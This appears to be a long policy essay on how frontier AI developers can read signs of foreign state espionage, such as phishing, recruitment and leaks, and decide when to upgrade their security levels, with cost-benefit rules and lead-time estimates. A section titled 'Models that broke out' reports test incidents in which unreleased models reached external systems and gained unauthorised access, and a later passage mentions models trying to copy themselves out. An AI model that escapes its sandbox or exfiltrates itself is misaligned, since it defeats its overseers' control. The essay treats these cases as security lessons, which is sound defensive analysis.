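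The tip that OpenAI received about SweetSpecter in May 2024 is a rare public example of a warning to an AI developer. It concerned who had received the phishing emails, and nothing OpenAI has published suggests that the source knew who had ordered the phishing or how much they cared about the result. How much a warning reveals depends on what its source saw. A list of email addresses shows who was selected as a target, while an intercepted order might show who requested the operation, the deadline and how many people were assigned to it.

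Suppose, with invented numbers, that American agencies have a 30 per cent chance of privately warning a developer in a given year if it is a priority target and a 5 per cent chance if it is not. If we start with a 10 per cent estimate that the developer is a priority target, a warning would raise it to 40 per cent, and a year without one would lower it to about 8 per cent. If McMaster is right that the agencies have not been looking hard enough, both chances of a warning might be a third as large. A warning would still raise the estimate to 40 per cent, but a year without one would lower it only to about 9 per cent.

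The public seldom hears about the best of these warnings because secrecy protects the source. If only six officers in Beijing knew about an order to target a company, publishing it would help their service find the leak. Jones writes in *25 Years After 9/11*, written evidence for the July hearing, that governments are often cautious about attributing covert operations because they want to protect sources and methods or fear escalation. The company may also want to keep quiet for the sake of its customers and share price.

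Employees also need security clearances to attend classified briefings, and they may not be free to repeat what they heard to the engineers who would have to act on it. They might ask for a new safeguard without being able to explain why.

Feith wants the government to set up lasting channels for sharing classified threat information with frontier developers and to help them vet staff. Defense One reports that the White House has told national security agencies to help protect advanced AI, but has not created a dedicated counterintelligence framework like the one for quantum computing.

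Feith also describes a *counterintelligence threshold*, the moment when a company's technology becomes important enough for a foreign service to want it. He argues that the US government has no systematic way to notice when a company crosses it. Officials too often find out because the company wins a defence contract or suffers an intrusion. OpenAI and Anthropic crossed the threshold long ago and officials know it, so his concern applies more to a small developer with a sudden breakthrough, or to a supplier like Mercor that holds larger companies' secrets. Such a company can infer almost nothing about whether it has crossed the threshold from a lack of government contact.

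Developers could fill part of the gap by warning one another. Just Security notes that they already share some information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, but have held back because they are unsure what antitrust law allows competitors to share. Comparing scans and recruitment approaches would help each developer see whether it is being targeted more than the others, but the same uncertainty could hinder this.

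### When a spy chief names a model

These warnings all describe the attacker from outside, but in September 2026 China's own intelligence chief wrote about two American models. Chen Yixin heads the Ministry of State Security, the agency with the most obvious interest in spying on foreign AI developers. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) describes his article in the journal of China's internet regulator. Chen presented Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking ability and warned that such capabilities threaten China's critical infrastructure. He did not allege that anyone had used either model against China.

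Such attention may lead to tasking, because intelligence services choose their targets according to their leaders' worries, and Chen runs the service himself. If he believes what he wrote, he will want to know what the models can do, who has access to them, and whether they have found flaws in Chinese systems. He also criticised "closed-source ecosystems". His own experts can't download Mythos and test it, so they may have to learn about it by other means.

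But a minister planning an operation against Anthropic has no need to publish an article revealing his interest. Chen listed six kinds of AI risk, beginning with threats to the Communist Party's political security. He also wrote about export controls and called for AI to serve poorer countries. Such an article has several domestic and diplomatic uses. The two models were also obvious examples, because Western governments had publicly raised concerns about the same capabilities.

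The models' fame could explain both the article and any order to spy on the companies. Suppose a security minister would name a famous hacking model in print within a year with probability 0.5 if its developer is a priority target, and 0.4 if it is not. The article would then raise a 10 per cent belief that the developer is a priority target to only about 12 per cent. These figures are invented. Analysts could improve on them by listing the technologies that Chen and his predecessors named in earlier articles and checking whether, in the following year, Chinese hackers targeted the makers of those technologies more often than the makers of equally well-known products.

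Even if Chen's concern becomes an order, it may be an order to learn about American AI hacking in general. Officers could carry it out by spying on a company that has access to Mythos or an American agency that uses it. If they did spy on Anthropic, they might value the list of flaws Mythos has found in widely used software more than the model's weights, because they could use the list to decide what to repair and what to exploit. The article therefore gives Anthropic more reason to protect its vulnerability findings than to conclude that a thousand people are working to steal the model.

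### What an order looks like

Direct evidence of tasking would be a document from inside the attacking organisation that names the target and the customer. A leak from the contractor i-Soon came close to this. In February 2024, an unknown person posted hundreds of the company's internal files on GitHub, including staff chats, sales material, lists of targets and the names of the government clients that had requested those targets.

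SentinelOne found at least 14 governments among the apparent victims, as well as NATO, universities and pro-democracy organisations in Hong Kong. The hacking firm had earned about $55,000 for documents from Vietnam's economy ministry. One chat showed that an employee had broken into a university that was not on the target list, and that a supervisor had dismissed this as an accident. These files show victims things that their own logs usually don't. The Vietnamese ministry could find out that somebody had paid for its documents, and how little, and the university could find out that nobody had asked for the break-in.

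SentinelOne describes no AI developers among i-Soon's victims. The firm allegedly sold to dozens of police and intelligence bureaus, so its work is a fair sample of the routine hacking that Chinese agencies were buying at the time, which apparently did not include access to AI companies. But much of the leaked material dates from before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Before then, few officials anywhere had heard of OpenAI. An agency would also be unlikely to give its most important target to a firm that competed for small contracts. The absence of AI developers from the leak is so good evidence about routine orders several years ago, but very weak evidence about top-priority orders today.

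SentinelOne also concluded that a hacking contractor's past victims are not a strong guide to its future ones, because its targets depend on which customer pays next. A developer therefore can't assume that a contractor with no history of attacking AI companies won't target it. Sales brochures in such files may also promise more than the contractor can deliver.

Leaks come even later than government warnings. American prosecutors allege that i-Soon began hacking in 2016, eight years before its files leaked. They did not announce charges until 2025.

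Martin mentions a more recent leak of technical documents, first reported by Recorded Future News earlier in 2026, that appear to describe a state-backed Chinese platform for rehearsing attacks on critical infrastructure in neighbouring countries. The platform may also be used to train AI for such attacks. The reported targets do not include American AI companies. If such a platform included a replica of a particular developer's data centre, that would be strong evidence that the developer was a priority target, because the replica would be useless for rehearsing attacks on anyone else.

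## What has made developers raise their security so far

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each published a policy on when they will strengthen their security, based on what their own models can do. None of the policies lists a foreign intelligence service's interest in the company as a trigger.

The present version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, dates from April. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025, and OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework.

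| Company | What triggers stronger security | Attackers the protections should stop | Attackers left out | What prompts a review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Models that could help make chemical or biological weapons, or greatly speed up AI research | Non-state attackers | States that specifically target the company, and insiders working for them | A risk report every three to six months, or a much more capable model |
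| Google | Models that reach a "critical capability level" | Insiders and well-resourced non-state groups, with stronger attackers added at higher levels | States, where the danger is weapons, hacking or manipulation | The calendar (once a year), or doubts about whether the policy is adequate |
| OpenAI | Models that reach "High" or "Critical" capability | Malicious people inside or outside the company, of unstated strength | Not stated | The calendar (once a year), with attention to new capabilities and incidents in the industry |

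### Anthropic's exclusion of targeted state attacks

For models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its "ASL-3" protections, named after the third of its AI Safety Levels. In an earlier version of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025, the security half of ASL-3 required a model to be "highly protected against non-state attackers" trying to steal its weights. The standard covered criminal gangs, corporate spies and state programmes that use broad, untargeted methods. It excluded state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, as well as about ten non-state groups with the resources of a state.

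The standard therefore does not cover the kind of attacker a priority target has to worry about. Anthropic left such attackers out because it judged that the model would not make them much more dangerous. That judgement was about the model's abilities, so learning that a state had singled the company out would not have changed it.

The same version narrowed what Anthropic promised about insiders. Anthropic (2026) records that the policy had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees whom a foreign service has recruited or coerced. The new wording excluded all state-compromised insiders, and all sophisticated insiders whoever they worked for. Later that month the company put ASL-3 into effect for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) attributes this to the growing risk that upcoming models would reach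 the threshold, and mentions that the previous model had not needed the protections.

A higher threshold concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic considers it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it observes AI doubling the rate of progress or expects it to. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told the American securities regulator that it had met this threshold, "based on what we expect from future models". Zinner (2026) notes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company's newest released model had not met it by itself.

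Crossing that line commits Anthropic to "moonshot" research on stopping the world's best-resourced attackers, which it had already begun by April, and to logging and analysing all critical AI development work. Anthropic thinks such models need protection at roughly RAND's SL4, but crossing the line does not commit it to that level. It recommends that level for the whole industry and says it cannot promise to follow the recommendation alone. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* explains that the countermeasures it once envisaged for later thresholds, such as robustness against misuse by states, would probably be difficult or impossible for one company.

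Evidence about attackers could still matter under the recommendation, which calls for developers to defend against the "strongest plausible threat actors" not bound by a credible safety regime. A confirmed operation by a top power would make that power a more plausible thief. But the policy calls for an unscheduled risk analysis only when Anthropic has a significantly more capable or riskier model, so Anthropic could wait until its next regular report to address such an operation.

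### Google and OpenAI

Google recommends "Security Level 2+" for models that could seriously help with weapons, cyber attacks or mass manipulation. This is RAND's SL2 with additions such as background checks, a dedicated insider-risk team and exercises that imitate well-resourced attackers. Google recommends SL3 once models have substantially accelerated AI development, and SL4 once they can fully automate the work of any of its AI research teams, but stresses that the whole industry would have to adopt SL4 together.

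Google's policy is the only one of the three that directly considers what states want. Google says that models good at hacking "might be of interest to well-resourced state actors", but concludes that higher security is probably not warranted, because defenders could use AI too and society could adapt after a theft. On weapons, it argues that the people who would gain most from the model are unlikely to be capable of stealing it. That overlooks a state that steals the weights to catch up in AI, which would get the weapons knowledge as well and might fail to protect its own copy.

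Google can also accept a lower level than it recommends if its security matches what other companies apply to similar models. A developer following that rule could meet the standard by keeping pace with its rivals, even if a foreign service had targeted it rather than them. But Google promises an early review if it has reasonable grounds to think the policy's adequacy has been "materially undermined", and says the threat landscape may inform the measures it picks. Good evidence of a top-priority operation ought to be enough to prompt that review, but Google decides whether it is. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis that welcomes the move to 2+, criticises the policy for relying on internal judgement with limited outside accountability.

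OpenAI requires safeguards before it deploys a model with High capability, and extra safety and security controls during development for one with Critical capability. The second requirement began to apply on 1 September 2026, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the Astra model had reached the Critical threshold for hacking. In its 2025 policy, OpenAI had said it expected to update the policy before any model reached that threshold. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI announced the rewrite two weeks before the designation. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* still described a framework for its new practices as work in progress.

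The main gap in OpenAI's policy is that it doesn't specify how strong an attacker it is designed to withstand. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, asked the company to discuss which threats and actors it plans to withstand and which it does not. The security chapter of OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with new laws, describes encryption, approval by several people and checks on staff, but it doesn't name a class of outside attacker either. As a result, nobody outside the company can tell when attackers have become too strong for its protections.

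### What outside rules ask for

The European Union's rules come closest to requiring developers to state which attackers their security is meant to stop. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must set a security goal that specifies these attackers, including outsiders who don't work for a state, insiders, and "other expected threat actors". OpenAI's governance framework is only the public summary of the document that the Code requires, so OpenAI may have specified the attackers in the full version.

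A developer that has received a credible warning about a foreign service would struggle to argue that the service isn't "expected". But the only factor the Code requires every signatory to consider when setting the goal is its models' current and future capabilities. The Code doesn't specify how much evidence of a state's interest makes an attack expected. Like Google's policy, it calls for a fresh assessment every year, or earlier if there are reasonable grounds to think the framework has become inadequate.

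California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires less. The largest developers must publish how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised changes or transfer by insiders or outsiders, but they don't have to say how capable an attacker their security is meant to stop. They must also review their frameworks every year and report critical safety incidents to the state. Theft of weights counts as such an incident only if it leads to death or injury, so developers would not have to report a foreign service that copied a model and studied it.

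The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, is mainly about oversight. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that it advocated steps similar to Anthropic's use of embedded evaluators, outside experts with much the same access as employees. Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and that minimum standards for internal controls were due by 31 January 2027. Those standards may cover the protection of weights. None of the three commitments depends on who is attacking the companies.

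### OpenAI's new locks in 2025

In July 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had tightened security after what it saw as targeting by Chinese rivals. Wilkins lists the measures in *Increasingly Paranoid OpenAI Has Installed Fingerprint Scanners and Airgapped Systems*. OpenAI had put fingerprint scanners in its offices, strengthened physical security at its data centres and enlarged its cyber security team. Its computers could connect to the outside internet only with approval. It also limited who could know about a sensitive project and where they could discuss it, a practice called "information tenting".

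OpenAI's response to DeepSeek's release of a rival model in January 2025 is the clearest reported case of a developer raising its security because of a sign that somebody was targeting it. OpenAI believed the model had drawn on ChatGPT's answers. But the new measures were poorly suited to that threat, because a fingerprint scanner doesn't stop a customer from asking ChatGPT questions. They would do far more against a dishonest employee, a visitor or a hacker already on the network.

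The timing also suggests that DeepSeek was not the original cause. According to TechCrunch's summary of the same report, OpenAI sped up an existing clampdown after January. OpenAI had already used tenting while developing its o1 model, released in 2024. Wilkins suggests two other motives. OpenAI had signed a $200 million contract with the American defence department about a month earlier, and Meta was reportedly offering some OpenAI staff bonuses as high as nine figures to move. Tenting fits the second motive well, since employees who leave for a rival can pass on only what they were allowed to learn.

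Chinese copying may well have led OpenAI to raise its security sooner, but there is little evidence that it determined which protections the company chose. The copying was also a sign of commercial interest from a competitor, so OpenAI could have responded without believing that Chinese intelligence had made it a priority target.

### Tented offices and former spies

By November 2026, the Financial Times was reporting similar precautions at several companies, now explicitly as defences against state espionage. Its account, as summarised by Constantin, relied partly on people familiar with the companies' plans. OpenAI had hired from the CIA and closed off parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces". Meta had put its most advanced AI researchers in a building that other staff could not enter, and even senior vice-presidents needed approval to visit. Anthropic had hired people from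 American intelligence into "internal risk" roles, where they watched its own employees.

The report appeared soon after the arrest over the recorder at OpenAI, the charges in the Palantir case and the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive, but some of the companies' security changes came before these cases. OpenAI appointed Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, as its head of corporate security in August 2025. Anthropic set up a national security advisory council the same year, with a former deputy director of the CIA among its members. The published account gives no dates for most of the office changes, so it is unclear whether the cases of autumn 2026 prompted them.

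Many of the measures also have several uses. A turnstile keeps out journalists and competitors as well as spies, and a council of former officials can help a company win government contracts. A company with thousands of employees, valuable secrets and military customers would have good reasons to hire from the CIA even without a secret warning, though it is possible that it received one.

Anthropic's "internal risk" roles are more telling, because they involve looking for people its ASL-3 standard excluded from the threats it covers, such as employees recruited by a foreign service. A company may work hard to catch such employees without promising to succeed, so an outsider who judged Anthropic only by its published standard would underestimate its efforts. The hires show that Anthropic takes the danger seriously, but not that it has ever found such an employee.

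Anthropic said in plans published in 2024 that it would search its premises for listening devices and adapt the searches to specific events, threats or incidents. This is a rare case in which a warning sign was meant to change security directly. A search costs little and takes a day or two, so a company can order one on weak evidence. Anthropic also intended to plant fake model weights as decoys, which could give it better evidence.

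### Models that broke out

The best-documented security changes of 2026 followed an incident in OpenAI's own testing, not foreign espionage. In August, OpenAI restricted network access and permissions across its research systems and strengthened its *sandboxes*, the closed environments in which it tests models. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI made these changes after an unreleased model reached external systems during a hacking test. OpenAI also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards.

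Anthropic made changes that month for a similar reason. On 30 July, it had disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems after an error in an outside company's test environment left the models connected to the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to "a failure of operational security".

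There is little doubt that these incidents caused the changes, because the companies described the incidents themselves, gave them as the reason, and acted within weeks. They have published no comparable evidence about foreign intelligence services. Some of the changes also protect against those services, however, because it is harder to smuggle a copy of a model's weights out of a research network that the model itself cannot escape.

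### Anthropic's delayed training run

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay *pretraining*, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic had separately paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the filters that detect misuse. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, calls the pretraining delay a delay to the model's release.

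Amodei bases his argument for slowing down on capability, writing that AI is surpassing people in one field after another and that developers have reached the "most treacherous stretch of the journey". Johnson's article gives the dangers as misuse by customers and unauthorised actions by models, such as hacking, neither of which is espionage. Anthropic had also declared less than three weeks earlier that it had met its threshold for accelerating AI research, the kind of event that is a reason for more protection under its policy.

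No public evidence suggests that a secret warning about foreign spies played a part in the decision, and the capability explanation accounts for it without one. Still, Anthropic would probably not announce such a warning, and Amodei's statement about incidents may not cover a warning about something that hadn't happened yet. It is also unclear how much of the six weeks would go towards stopping thieves, because "security" in Amodei's essay and the coverage of it refers at least as much to controlling the company's own models.

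### Google after Operation Aurora

The best precedent for a company rebuilding its defences because of a foreign intrusion is Google's response to an attack it detected in mid-December 2009. On 12 January 2010, its chief legal officer, David Drummond, published a blog post called *A new approach to China*. He wrote that the attack was highly sophisticated and targeted, that it came from China, and that the attackers had stolen intellectual property. They had also hit at least twenty other large companies. The security company McAfee named the campaign Operation Aurora, after a folder name it found in the malware.

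The New York Times reported that April how the attackers had got in, citing a person with direct knowledge of the investigation. The attack began with an instant message to a Google employee in China, who clicked on a link to a malicious website that gave the attackers control of the computer. The campaign used a flaw in Internet Explorer that Microsoft had not yet fixed. From the employee's computer, the attackers reached those of software developers at Google's headquarters in California, and then the source code repository for Gaia, the system that checked users' passwords across Google's services. They seemed to know the names of Gaia's developers in advance.

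Those names are good evidence that the attackers researched Google carefully. They also attacked twenty other companies, which makes it less clear that Google ranked above the rest, although they may have wanted something different from each. At Google they apparently wanted several things. Drummond believed that a primary goal was to read the email of Chinese human rights activists, and said that the attackers had got into only two accounts and had not seen the contents of any messages. In 2013, the Washington Post reported that they had also reached a database containing years of information about American surveillance orders. An intelligence service that read those orders could learn which of its own agents the Americans were watching.

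Who ordered the operation remains disputed. An American diplomatic cable leaked later in 2010 cited a Chinese contact who said that members of China's top leadership had directed it. This was only one person's secondhand claim, and China denied involvement.

Within a day of the announcement, Google was encrypting all Gmail connections by default. In March it stopped censoring its Chinese search engine and redirected users to a site in Hong Kong. By the end of May, the Financial Times reported that Google was phasing out Windows on employees' computers.

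The deeper problem was that Google, like most companies, had relied on a *perimeter* to protect its internal network. Firewalls kept strangers out, and remote employees came in through an encrypted connection called a VPN. A computer inside the perimeter could reach many internal services simply because it was on the network, so one click in China had given the attackers that same access. Better firewalls would not have solved this, because some employee at a company of that size will always click on something malicious.

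Google's solution was BeyondCorp, a design in which being on the office network gives a computer no special rights. *BeyondCorp*, a 2014 paper by Rory Ward and Betsy Beyer, starts from the assumption that the internal network is as dangerous as the public internet. Each company computer has a digital certificate that identifies it, and a central inventory records whether its software is up to date. When an employee opens an internal application, a gateway checks who they are, which computer they are using and what state it is in, then allows or refuses that request. An engineer in a café goes through the same checks as one in the office and doesn't need a VPN.

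Under a system like BeyondCorp, the attackers who controlled the Chinese employee's computer could have opened only what that employee was allowed to open on it. To reach Gaia, they would have had to compromise one of its developers directly or find a flaw in the gateway. BeyondCorp would do much less against a Gaia developer recruited by a foreign service, because the developer would pass every check as an authorised person on an approved machine.

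Google began the project in 2011, and in December 2014 Ward and Beyer were still describing the move in the present tense. One difficulty was the inventory, which had to combine records from more than a dozen sources that often disagreed about the same computer. Google also had to keep thousands of people working during the move, so it first monitored employees' traffic to see what the new rules would break, then moved people over once nearly everything they did would still work. It was still publishing advice from the migration in 2017. It therefore took several years to get from the decision to protection that worked for most of the company.

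Google redesigned its internal network because of a confirmed theft from it, not because of suspicious messages or an estimate of the company's rank on a Chinese list of targets. There had been signs of interest in Google's users. According to Drummond's post, outsiders had routinely been getting into the accounts of dozens of activists' supporters around the world, probably through phishing or malware on the users' own computers. Google also did not have to settle who had ordered the theft, because an internal network that trusted every computer on it would have been just as open to a criminal gang.

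## When the signals justify declaring a security level obsolete

Google rebuilt its internal network after thieves had already been inside it. An AI developer that wants to act before a theft has to spend a great deal of money on weaker evidence. The argument for doing so runs as follows:

1. Designers build a security level to stop a particular class of attacker.
2. Signs that a developer can observe may show that a stronger or more committed class of attacker is now working against it.
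3. Such signs may therefore show that its security level no longer fits.

### How well the argument holds

RAND defined its five security levels by the attackers each should stop, so the argument's starting point holds for any developer that uses them. The attacker's purpose matters as well as its strength. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft from a non-profit task force that works with AI companies, adapts the American rules for buildings that hold secret intelligence. Which rules apply depends on whether the owner mainly fears theft of the weights or also fears sabotage and the loss of training methods. If recruiters start asking a developer's staff about training methods, a building designed mainly to protect the weights may no longer be adequate, even if the attackers are no stronger.

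How much a sign tells a developer depends on its current security level. In the earlier illustration, one narrow phishing campaign left an 88 per cent chance that some intelligence service had singled the developer out, but only a 25 per cent chance that the developer was a priority target. A developer whose protections are meant for criminals should conclude that it is probably defending against the wrong kind of attacker. Even so, a service that pays a contractor to break into a few inboxes may never mount the $10 million operation that SL4 is meant to stop. A developer already at SL4 learns much less from the same emails, because it needs to know whether it is one of a top power's few most important targets.

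The leading developers appear to be well short of SL4. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, summarises a Financial Times report of 4 December in which two people familiar with the matter placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. *Closing the AI Security Gap* gives a similar estimate for frontier developers in general.

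Companies in that position hardly need signs to conclude that they are targets. Each top cyber power can run more than a hundred standard operations a year, and it would be surprising if none were aimed at the makers of the best AI models. This is an inference from motive and capacity, and no published order confirms it. If it is right, SL3 was obsolete for these companies before anyone looked for signs, and it may never have been adequate.

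Deciding that a security level is obsolete is separate from deciding to upgrade it. A developer might sensibly upgrade when it estimates a 15 per cent chance of a top-priority operation, even though its present level is probably still adequate. Another might decide against upgrading at 60 per cent because the only available upgrade costs too much or would barely help.

### When an upgrade is worth its cost

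A simple rule helps with that choice. The developer should upgrade when

p × (q_old − q_new) × L > C

In the rule, p is the probability of a top-priority operation against the developer, and q_old and q_new are the chances that such an operation steals the weights under the old and new security levels. L is the loss from a theft, and C is the cost of the upgrade. The expected loss is p × q_old × L under the old level and p × q_new × L under the new one, so the left side of the rule is the expected loss that the upgrade prevents. All the figures have to cover the same period.

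In an invented case, a theft would cost $20 billion and the upgrade would cut the theft's chance of success from 0.3 to 0.1. If a top-priority operation were certain, the upgrade would prevent an expected loss of 0.2 × $20 billion, or $4 billion. An upgrade that costs $0.4 billion breaks even when p, the probability of such an operation, is 10 per cent, and one that costs $1.6 billion breaks even at 40 per cent. The table applies both thresholds to the beliefs from the earlier illustration.

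| Belief that the developer is a priority target | Expected loss prevented | Upgrade costing $0.4 billion | Upgrade costing $1.6 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, before any sign | $0.4 billion | Breaks even | Not worth it |
| 25%, after one narrow phishing campaign | $1.0 billion | Worth it | Not worth it |
| 57%, after a second, independent sign | $2.3 billion | Worth it | Worth it |

The cheaper upgrade is already worth its cost at the starting estimate, so the developer has no reason to wait for a sign. The developer needs signs to justify only the expensive upgrade. If the second sign came from the same researcher as the first, the estimate should rise only to 29 per cent. A developer that missed the connection would spend $1.6 billion to prevent an expected loss of less than $1.2 billion.

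The result also depends on whose loss L measures. If L counts only the developer's own loss, a board could apply the rule correctly and still leave everyone else badly protected. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a policy essay by Nevo, a co-author of RAND's 2024 report, argues that an AI company bears only a fraction of the harm from a theft or sabotage, and that a company that invests heavily in security when its competitors don't falls behind them. Suppose that only $5 billion of the $20 billion loss would fall on the developer. The cheaper upgrade would then be worthwhile only if p were at least 40 per cent, and the expensive one would never be worthwhile, because it could prevent a loss of at most $1 billion.

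The two chances of theft, q_old and q_new, are the hardest numbers to estimate. Some of RAND's experts thought SL3 was enough against every attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder a top-priority operation. If either group is right, q_old and q_new are nearly equal, so no sign could justify the upgrade.

*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario about very fast AI progress, counts a security level as reached if it has a 95 per cent chance of preventing the attacker it is meant to stop from stealing the weights within two months. If each two-month period were an independent attempt, such a level would fail within a year with probability 1 − 0.95^6, or about 26 per cent. A top-priority operation can last for years, so the q_new of 0.1 in the example may be optimistic. With a q_new of 0.26 and the same q_old of 0.3, even the $0.4 billion upgrade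 would need a p of 50 per cent.

The rule understates the upgrade's value because it leaves out the benefits against weaker attackers. Thiergart and colleagues also expect defences against states to overlap substantially with those against an AI model that tries to copy itself out. But a full SL5 data centre would cost far more than $1.6 billion, and Nevo estimates that government-owned facilities of this kind would need tens of billions. If the upgrade cost $20 billion and still reduced the chance of theft by 0.2, it would be worth the expense only if a theft cost more than $100 billion, even if an operation were certain.

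### How long stronger protection takes to build

*Lead time* is the time between deciding to build stronger protection and having it work. Because of this delay, p has to be a forecast for the date when the new protection will be ready. Suppose a developer puts p at 25 per cent today but expects its next two models to raise it to 45 per cent in two years. If the $1.6 billion upgrade takes two years, the developer should start now, even though p is still below the 40 per cent threshold. The forecast can also be lower than today's figure, since a group that is targeting the policy team during trade negotiations may have moved on before the upgrade is finished.

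| Source | What has to be ready | Estimated time | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | Urgent measures, such as fewer copies of the weights | Mostly within about a year | Management makes them a priority |
| RAND | Critical measures against the most capable attackers | Perhaps five years from 2024 | Somebody actively pushes for them |
| Dean | Weight protection, from level 3 to level 5 | About 12 months | The government makes it a top priority |
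| Thiergart and colleagues | The ability to switch to SL5 | By 2028 or 2029 | Long-lead work began in early 2026 |
| Thiergart and colleagues | The switch itself | Within six months | All the long-lead work is finished |

The time needed to reach SL4 presumably falls between RAND's two figures. SL4 requires everything in the lower levels, plus hardware limits that may change how a company sets up its data centres. An emergency government programme might get there faster, since Dean's 12 months for reaching SL5 include reaching SL4 first.

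*Security*, a talk from May 2025, estimated that most frontier developers were just finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. Nineteen months later, the Financial Times' sources put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. These are rough judgements by different people, but they suggest that moving up a single level can take well over a year.

The estimates for SL5 roughly agree, though they are not independent. The task force adopted RAND's definition of the level, and Nevo worked on RAND's report. Dean also reports polls at security workshops, where respondents tended to think SL5 would take more than six months even if the government gave it the highest priority.

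Buildings and chips cause much of the delay. Thiergart and colleagues warn that security features in AI chips take years to develop, and that customers have to influence the manufacturer during the design stage. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* expects secure facilities and hardware supply chains to take years too. *Implications of the AI Security Gap* adds software as a cause. RAND's SL5 benchmark calls for code that the company wrote itself or got from an extremely reliable source, but researchers at a frontier developer use a vast number of outside programs.

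Running a finished model is easier to secure than training one. In August 2026 RAND concluded that SL5 data centres for running finished models could be built with proven technology, and recommended starting on detailed designs and prototypes. A developer could move one especially dangerous model into such a centre and keep its training and research systems at a lower level, provided the model's users could accept the restrictions.

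The long lead times are a reason to separate the decision to prepare for SL5 from the decision to switch it on. The task force aims to do the slow work first, so that a company can switch on SL5 quickly if it later chooses to. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* gives a target of three to six months for the switch.

Suppose the preparation costs $0.1 billion and the switch another $1.2 billion, with the same $20 billion loss and the same chances of theft. At a belief of 10 per cent, doing everything at once would cost $1.3 billion to prevent an expected loss of $0.4 billion. But there might be a 15 per cent chance that later signs will raise the belief to 60 per cent, and an 85 per cent chance that it will fall to about 1 per cent. If it rises, the switch will cost $1.2 billion and prevent an expected loss of $2.4 billion, a net gain of $1.2 billion.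 A 15 per cent chance of that gain is worth $0.18 billion, more than the preparation costs. The developer should therefore prepare before it has any signs, and make the switch only if later signs justify it.

### Signs that come too late or never come

That calculation depends on the signs appearing before the theft. If half of all thefts happened before the company could complete the switch, the switch would prevent only $1.2 billion of expected loss. That equals its cost, so the money spent preparing for it would be wasted.

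A serious objection to relying on signs is that they may come too late. In Dean's forecast, China steals the most advanced American model early in 2027, and the US government finds out within a month but helps the company rebuild its security only after that. A standard operation on RAND's scale lasts about a year at most, so protection that takes two years to build would not stop the operation whose phishing emails prompted it. It might stop the next one, since an intelligence service that wanted this year's model will probably want its successor.

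The developer can reduce the delay by acting on early signs instead of waiting for a confirmed intrusion, and by keeping ready cheap measures that can be put in place within days. Neither helps against an attacker who leaves no early signs. RAND found that most advanced intrusions go undiscovered for years. Many of the national security experts it consulted said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew about had never become public.

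A developer that upgraded only after seeing signs would therefore be best protected against careless attackers. It can avoid this by including most of the danger from stealthy attackers in its starting estimate, based on what it holds and which states want it. Any signs that appear can then raise the estimate, but the developer doesn't need them to justify its basic protections.

### False signs and interested parties

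An attacker who knows that certain signs trigger an expensive response can fake them. At i-Soon's alleged prices, phishing nine researchers would cost at most $675,000. If that provoked a $1.6 billion upgrade, the victim would spend more than two thousand times as much as the attacker, and its research might slow down. A fake campaign aimed at the weights could also draw guards away from the people who know the training methods. None of the published cases involving AI developers looks like a fake, so this danger is an inference from attackers' incentives.

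Allowing for fakes lowers the likelihood ratio. In the earlier example, a stranger's request for results from an unreleased project raised the estimated probability that the company was a priority target from 10 to 36 per cent. If fakers and curious rivals made such requests twice as common at companies that are not priority targets, the estimate would rise only to 22 per cent. Expensive actions should therefore depend on signs that are hard to fake, such as a year spent befriending one engineer, because an attacker who puts that much effort into a deception is seriously interested in the company anyway.

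Attackers can suppress signs more easily than they can fake them. They can hire criminals, work through a supplier, or stop sending emails once they have a source inside. Security staff should be especially suspicious if a persistent campaign ends suddenly even though nobody blocked it.

The developer's own interests can distort the evidence too. A company that declares itself a priority target may win sympathy, government help or tighter export controls on its competitors. A company about to sell shares has reason to play down the danger, as may managers who dislike measures that slow research. Outsiders can't correct for this if they see only the company's conclusion, so they need access to the dated record of signs and the estimates staff made before the event. Six companies have agreed to hire outside auditors, who could check both.

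### Whether capability is a better trigger

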